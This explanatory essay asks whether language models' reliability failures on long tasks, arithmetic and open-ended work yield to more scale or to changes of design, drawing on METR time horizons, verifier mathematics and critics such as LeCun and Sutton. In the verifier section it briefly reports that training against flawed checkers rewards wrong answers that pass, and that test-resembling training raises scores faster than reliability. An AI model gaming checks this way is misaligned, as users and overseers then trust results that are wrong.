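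Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, either because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record contained no errors, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, so increasing model size had largely solved the problem with length. But when the record contained errors, even these models did worse, and their accuracy kept falling as the share of errors rose.

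Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its input contains its earlier ones. A model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their input, so increasing model size didn't help and seems to have made the effect stronger.

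The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions, by contrast, stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation history. Removing earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning therefore removed a weakness that more parameters had not, though it counts as scaling only in the broad sense.

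Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The team measured how many words' values a model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without intermediate steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six, although both have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, could add more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps.

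GPT-5's result is a poor guide to most long projects, because they can't be split up and done in any order the way adding a list of numbers can. But the team also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including GAIA.

### Failures on longer puzzles

Two well-known papers had taken failures on longer problems as evidence that models can't really reason. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 percent. Dziri's group argued that models match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of following a general procedure. They also proved that, under assumptions much like LeCun's, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1 exponentially as a problem grows.

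That proof has the same weakness as LeCun's argument, because it doesn't establish how low the error rate per step can go or how many errors a system could learn to correct. In the experiment, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59 percent when multiplying three-digit numbers to 4 percent with four-digit ones. Long multiplication takes nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit ones, so if GPT-4 had made errors at a constant rate per product, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 39 percent. Compounding alone can't explain the drop. Either each step became harder in the longer problem, as in the running-sum test, or GPT-4 had no general procedure for multiplication, as Dziri's group thought.

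Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. Models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones, even when the prompt contained the solution algorithm. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity.

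Sinha and colleagues reply that the models followed the right plan for many moves before they slipped, so they had found the plan but failed to carry it out. The horizon formula supports this explanation. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate will look like a sudden collapse. A model with 99 percent accuracy per move would solve 73 percent of towers with five discs, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and practically none with ten. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm made so little difference.

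Other critics objected to the test itself. In his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the solutions to the largest towers exceeded the models' output limits and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a short program to print the moves, they could write one.

These objections do not explain some of Apple's results. One model solved tower puzzles that take 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Neither compounding errors nor output limits can explain that. Shojaee's group suggested that such crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this another long-tail failure. Models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limits.

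### Time horizons

METR tests AI agents on longer and more realistic tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. This length is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is defined in the same way. Both horizons refer to the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

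METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, suggested that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Agents have since improved quickly. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a 50 percent horizon of 4 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

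METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a revised set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

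Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50 percent and about one hour at 80 percent. If the agent had the same constant risk of failure throughout every task, its 80 percent horizon would be nearly five hours under the horizon formula. The actual gap between the two horizons is larger because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

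METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, extending the curve through the two February figures gives about nine seconds, while the constant-risk formula, starting from the same 50 percent figure, gives nearly 13 minutes. METR expects the 99 percent horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, since the 50 and 80 percent trends are alike. But a business that needs 99 percent success can't tell from METR's chart which tasks to hand over to AI.

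Statisticians have also questioned what the lengths mean. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

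Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is evidence against treating the minutes a task takes a human as a count of steps. A half-hour task evidently doesn't always give an agent ten times as many chances to fail as a three-minute one.

### Tasks inside AI companies

Agents do worse on the work that AI companies' own staff give them. In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report on how its researchers use coding agents, with more detail on where the agents' performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI had said in September that its system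 could do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Both reports can be accurate, because an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task may still fail many three-hour ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate 80 percent horizons for this kind of work. Faisal reports Naam's results as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also estimated that METR's method would predict horizons for the same models 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

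These ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index instead of measuring them. Some of the tasks that employees assign may also be impossible, and an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to that. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent success at any length.

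But there are good reasons to expect some gap. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own engineers know the code and need less time for the same work. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and software scores them. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead.

### Slow or unclear feedback

The November update also includes tasks that software can't score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. There has been some progress on the first task. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model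 had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind for anyone to fit a reliable trend to them yet.

Training is a likely cause of the difference, since reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

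Poor feedback also makes LeCun's second assumption more realistic. A programming agent that breaks something may see a test fail within seconds and fix it, but an agent that chooses a poor research direction in its first hour may get no sign of the mistake for weeks, and everything it does in the meantime will build on that choice. Small errors should therefore compound most in work with slow feedback, the kind of work METR's main chart covers least.

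### Risk within a task

Even for tasks that software can score, time horizons don't show whether errors compound as LeCun described. In 2025 Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a human, which would give every agent a half-life. Curves in which the risk falls as a task goes on later fitted METR's data better, and Ord changed his mind. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the constant-risk curve with METR's on mathematical programming problems and found that the two curves ranked models in much the same way.

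Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the shape of such a curve can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent fails 1 percent of steps in half of its tasks and 10 percent of steps in the other half. Its overall failure rate starts at 5.5 percent per step. After 50 steps, the rate has fallen to about 1.1 percent, because the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks. The risk appears to fall even though it stays constant within each task.

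Repeated runs can help test whether risk stays constant during a task. If it does, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If risk rises during a task, the chance that both short attempts succeed should be higher.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that required four successful runs instead of one. This made the 50 percent horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, while constant risk would have made it four times shorter. This suggests that risk rises as a task goes on. Another possible explanation is that longer tasks are more likely to include something the agent can never do. Such failures are bias, not variance, and don't come from small slips adding up. Consistent with this explanation, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of METR's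 sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent.

The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models. He gave them the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the shared steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the problem had twice as many steps in total. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to contribute most to the drop. Reasoning may therefore prevent self-conditioning without making a step in a long task as easy as the same step in a short one.

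To settle the question for real work, researchers would have to run similar experiments on realistic projects whose first part is also a complete task. They would run the first part alone and the whole project many times each, check the agent's work at the same intermediate point, and plant mistakes to see how often the agent finds and repairs them. They would also need to compare models of several sizes trained the same way. If larger models made fewer errors per step and repaired more of the planted ones, scaling would lengthen the tasks that people can safely delegate, even if they require a 99 percent success rate. LeCun's argument would be strongest if planted mistakes ruined long projects about as often with the largest model as with the smallest.

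## Whether the cures are more scale or a change of design

Language models have become better at arithmetic and long tasks. Advocates of scale and advocates of new designs both claim credit, partly because the word "scaling" has become vague. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that he wouldn't call the current heavy spending on reinforcement learning scaling at all. He said that if someone finds an entirely different way to train models, one could ask, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

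Some cures, such as deducting points for wrong answers, require neither a larger model nor a new architecture. For the others, it helps to compare models of similar size with and without the change, and to look at which failures remain.

### Reasoning training

The steps a reasoning model writes out serve as working memory, because the model can read back a subtotal instead of computing everything at once. Reinforcement learning makes steps that lead to high scores more likely.

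The best comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, which could add up far longer lists of numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test. Computation explains part of the difference, since R1 had extra training and writes much more per answer, but size can't explain it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces OpenAI's chart for o1, which shows accuracy on a mathematics contest rising smoothly with the computation used in training and in answering. Researchers had to change the training objective before they could use computation this way, so reasoning training is a redesign that gave developers something new to scale.

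Scaling barely reduces some failures, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's errors on pictures. Sutskever described a programming assistant that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He guessed that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or that developers may choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. If the second guess is right, more of the same training would raise test scores faster than reliability.

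### Tools and retrieved documents

Tools do part of the model's job. With Python, the model only has to write a program and report its result. Running the program avoids errors such as failing to carry a digit or choosing a likely word over the correct one. This was enough to fix Phi-2's trouble with reworded arithmetic problems.

The scaffold around the model also matters. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds on the same series of small models. With the smallest model, at 0.75 billion parameters, the paper's own scaffold scored 0.66 out of 1 and another, pi, scored 0.17. Pi's score rose by 0.72 as the models grew to 4.7 billion parameters, so switching scaffolds on the smallest model gained about two-thirds as much as making the model six times larger. The paper's scaffold led at every size, but each score averages only 17 or 18 results. The models also differed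 in the numerical precision of their parameters, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate.

Document retrieval is meant to fix missing and outdated facts. A search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could supply many facts only when they saw the original text leading up to them. That experiment tested memory, but it suggests how much retrieval can help, because a passage that states the answer should help at least as much as text that only leads up to it.

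Retrieval can still fail at two points. Let $h$ be the chance that the search finds the right passage, $u$ the chance that the model then answers correctly, and $g$ its chance of answering correctly when the search fails. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = hu + (1-h)g$$

Suppose a search finds the right passage 90 percent of the time, the model uses that passage correctly 95 percent of the time, and it answers correctly 30 percent of the time when the search fails. Accuracy is then 88.5 percent. A more knowledgeable model that answered correctly after 60 percent of failed searches would add only 3 points, while a better search that found the right passage 98 percent of the time would add about 5. Failed searches account for 7 of the original 11.5 points of error, and a cautious model could turn those errors into "I don't know". The other 4.5 points come from misusing the right passage, and a model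 has less reason to abstain when it has that passage. Retrieval also doesn't help if the document is wrong.

### Verifiers

A verifier can turn many unreliable attempts into one reliable answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1 percent of its tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} = 0.993$$

With an exact checker, the system can discard the wrong answers and almost always deliver a right one.

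Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 tries, 100 are right, and 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers also pass. Only about half of the accepted answers are right. More tries don't help, because they add right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. If the model is right with probability $q$ and the checker passes a share $f$ of wrong answers, then

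$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)f}$$

| Model's success rate per try | Checker passes 1% of wrong answers | Passes 0.1% | Passes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A developer who wants 99 percent of accepted answers to be right can either make the checker a hundred times stricter or raise the model's success rate from 1 to 50 percent, so scale and redesign can substitute for each other here. But no checker can help if the model never produces a right answer.

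An exact checker, Lean, made possible the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to produce. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so $f$ is practically zero, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do that without reading the whole proof. Advocates of scale and advocates of redesign can both cite this result, because a general-purpose model worked on the proof and hand-written logic checked it.

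Several tries can also make up for a smaller model. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter coding model given eight tries with a 32-billion-parameter model given one. The small model won on two of four tests (87.5 to 85.1 percent and 58.2 to 56.6) and lost on the other two (74.2 to 77.9 and 19.8 to 27.1). In practice, the extra tries help only if the user has a way to pick out the attempt that works. Size still helped when the number of tries was equal. A 14-billion-parameter model with eight tries beat the 3-billion one on all four tests.

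Developers can also use a verifier in training. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to write scripts for speeding up programs on graphics chips, partly from the results of running them. When it had to improve an existing optimisation, 59 percent of its scripts were correct and made the program at least twice as fast. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the larger models on this measure, scored 17 percent. The larger models had not had this specialised training, so the result shows how much such training helps on one narrow task.

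The method stops working where checking is slow or unreliable. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each answer, judging 500 takes 83 hours. Software tests run quickly but cover only the cases their writers thought of. Training against a flawed checker is worse, because it rewards wrong answers that pass. In the example with a 1 percent success rate and a 1 percent false acceptance rate, about half of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. A good checker for research plans or summaries may be as hard to build as a good model, which may be why agents have improved less at work that depends on judgement.

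### Proposals for redesign

In February 2025, Gary Marcus pointed out in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that developers were demonstrating reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, where they could generate huge amounts of verified data. He doubted that the approach would work as well in the open-ended real world.

Marcus has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra or logic. The network recognises patterns, and the symbolic part applies its rules the same way to every case, however unusual. A language model that runs Python or submits proofs to Lean for checking is a hybrid of this kind, and such hybrids have produced some of AI's most dependable results. However, everyday knowledge has no equivalent checker. Marcus also wrote that AI companies were making only "mild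 improvements", but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

Yann LeCun publicly ridiculed Marcus for arguing in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun now considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI Labs. The two positions are compatible because LeCun objects to language models, not to deep learning.

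A world model predicts what will happen if a system takes a certain action, so the system can compare actions before choosing one. LeCun favours a design called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of its input rather than every pixel or word. A system watching a street could predict where a car is going without predicting how every leaf will move.

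*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) tested the design on text by measuring how closely a text model's internal arrangement of concepts matched a vision model's. A JEPA with 109 million parameters matched the vision model more closely than language models up to 660 times larger that had trained on over 100 times as much text. This is evidence that design can matter more than size, but a closer match doesn't show that a model is more reliable. In the paper's experiments on web images, the training text also included captions written by a system built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, so the small model benefited from a larger one.

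By late 2026, world models had produced research results but little that outsiders could use. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI Labs' funding at 1.03 billion dollars and reports that preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says an AMI vice-president described the company in September as still in a "research and building phase". NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, developed with LeCun, that adjusts while it plans when its predictions are wrong.

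Sutskever says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He adds that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone else grading them, because people have a robust sense of how well they are doing.

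Evolution might explain why people learn to drive from relatively few examples, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming this way, and Sutskever infers that they have a better learning method. That is why he calls the present an "age of research", and his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised 3 billion dollars to pursue that research. He told Patel that he had ideas about what the method was but couldn't discuss them, so the interview contains no method that outsiders can test.

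Richard Sutton is more critical of language models, even though many people cite his bitter lesson to defend them. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that the models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He thinks they have no goal, so nothing in their ordinary use makes one response right and another wrong. He added that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". Training finds a solution to the problems in its data, but when several solutions work, nothing ensures that it finds one that will also work on other problems. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers had this problem.

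Patel replied that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so reinforcement learning could evidently give them a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but it has to act in the physical world to learn how that world behaves. His criticism fits pretraining better than it fits training on the results of running code, where the model finds out what its code does. It remains a strong criticism of a finished model that can't learn permanently from its mistakes at work.

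Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he considers catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills, "totally curable". The lab hopes to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, so Sutton evidently expects it to be large.

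Sara Hooker, formerly of Google DeepMind and Cohere, argues on economic grounds that "saturation in the architecture" will keep most developers from quadrupling their models' size each year (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). Her company, Adaption Labs, is working on models that adjust to a task without changes to their main parameters, for example by choosing among small add-on networks for each question.

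Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises her evidence, which includes Aya 23 8B beating BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. That comparison measures scale only by parameter count. A newer, smaller model may have trained on much more text, which is also scaling in the narrow sense.

By mid-2026 Adaption had released a test version of AutoScientist, which automates the choice of data and training settings. Hooker (2026) reported in *Gradient-Free Continual Learning* that it beat settings chosen by the company's own researchers, with win rates above 60 percent. These were internal evaluations of customised models, and they don't show whether the models fail less often in unfamiliar conditions. Hooker accepted that leading models remain large and that very large ones may still do better on rare tasks, but questioned whether that gain is worth its cost.

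### The reply from scale

People who favour scale can accept most of these inventions and argue that they help only in large models. The best reason to think so is that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. If a base model solves a problem once in a million tries, training has almost no successes to reinforce. If better pretraining raises that rate to once in a hundred, the same number of tries yields 10,000 times as many successes. Patel made a similar point to Sutton, who replied that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it and are then overtaken by methods that scale better.

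Advocates of scale also dispute that more pretraining has stopped producing gains. GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, which seemed to support reports that scaling was over. Transformer, an AI publication, set out the case that the drop was temporary, because data centres take time to build and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 fits that view, though better data may explain much of the fall.

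Larger models do better when other things are roughly equal. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions, and the larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average. But two of the smaller models were 24.4 points apart, more than the gap between any developer's two models. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) found much the same on a test of decisions for drones. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 14 to 66 percent between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but LFM2, from a different family, scored 68 percent with 2.6 billion. Neither result shows whether the better small models did well because of design, data or longer training.

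Redesign can help small models as well as large ones. The scaffold helped a model with 0.75 billion parameters, and training on the results of running code helped one with 8 billion. But redesign often still depends on scale, because most of these changes help more when developers add computation, and small models often learn from the output of large ones.

### Experiments that would separate the two readings

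A design change can do two different things that look alike in a single test. It can make computation more efficient, or it can remove errors that no amount of computation would remove. Suppose a failure rate falls with computation $C$ as

$$\text{error} = F + kC^{-a}$$

where $F$ is a floor, $k$ sets the size of the removable errors and $a$ sets how fast they shrink. The table takes $F$ as 5 percent, $k$ as 20 percent and $a$ as 0.3, all invented for illustration.

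| | Computation of 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Computation counts for ten times as much | 15.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Floor falls from 5% to 1% | 21.0% | 11.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

At the smallest scale, greater efficiency looks like the better change, but at the largest scale lowering the floor is clearly better. Researchers who test at only one size may therefore choose the wrong one. Value functions estimate partway through a task how well it is going. Sutskever describes them as an efficiency gain, since anything they make possible can also be done without them, only more slowly. He regards weak generalisation as more fundamental, so curing it might be more like lowering the floor.

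The most useful experiment would test each design at each size, as the scaffold study did, but over a much wider range, and would measure reliability. It should include unfamiliar conditions. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) trained world models of two sizes with and without a JEPA-like prediction target. In unfamiliar conditions, the target helped at both sizes. In familiar ones, its effect was mixed for the smaller model and negative for the larger. This is weak evidence because each version was trained only once, but it shows how developers who test only in familiar conditions could reject a change that improves robustness.

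Researchers could also train models of several sizes by reinforcement learning only on tasks a program can check, then have people judge the models' summaries and research plans without knowing which model wrote them. Steady improvement in the summaries and plans as computation increased would support Amodei's expectation that skills transfer, while a rise in mathematics scores without such improvement would support Marcus's doubt. To test Sutton's proposal, researchers could give a language-model agent and a continual learner the same experience and computation, change the environment, and measure how quickly each adapts and how much it forgets.

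Both sides would need to commit to predictions beforehand. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that experiments can refute the claim that error falls as a power law with computation, but not the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. The claim that we need new ideas is equally hard to refute unless someone names the idea and the failure it should remove. Hooker has made one checkable prediction, that leading developers won't enlarge their pretrained models another fourfold under the current architecture. If a developer does so while keeping the data and training method fixed, it could rerun Kelly and colleagues' test and count how many of the misjudged positions and miscounted objects remain.
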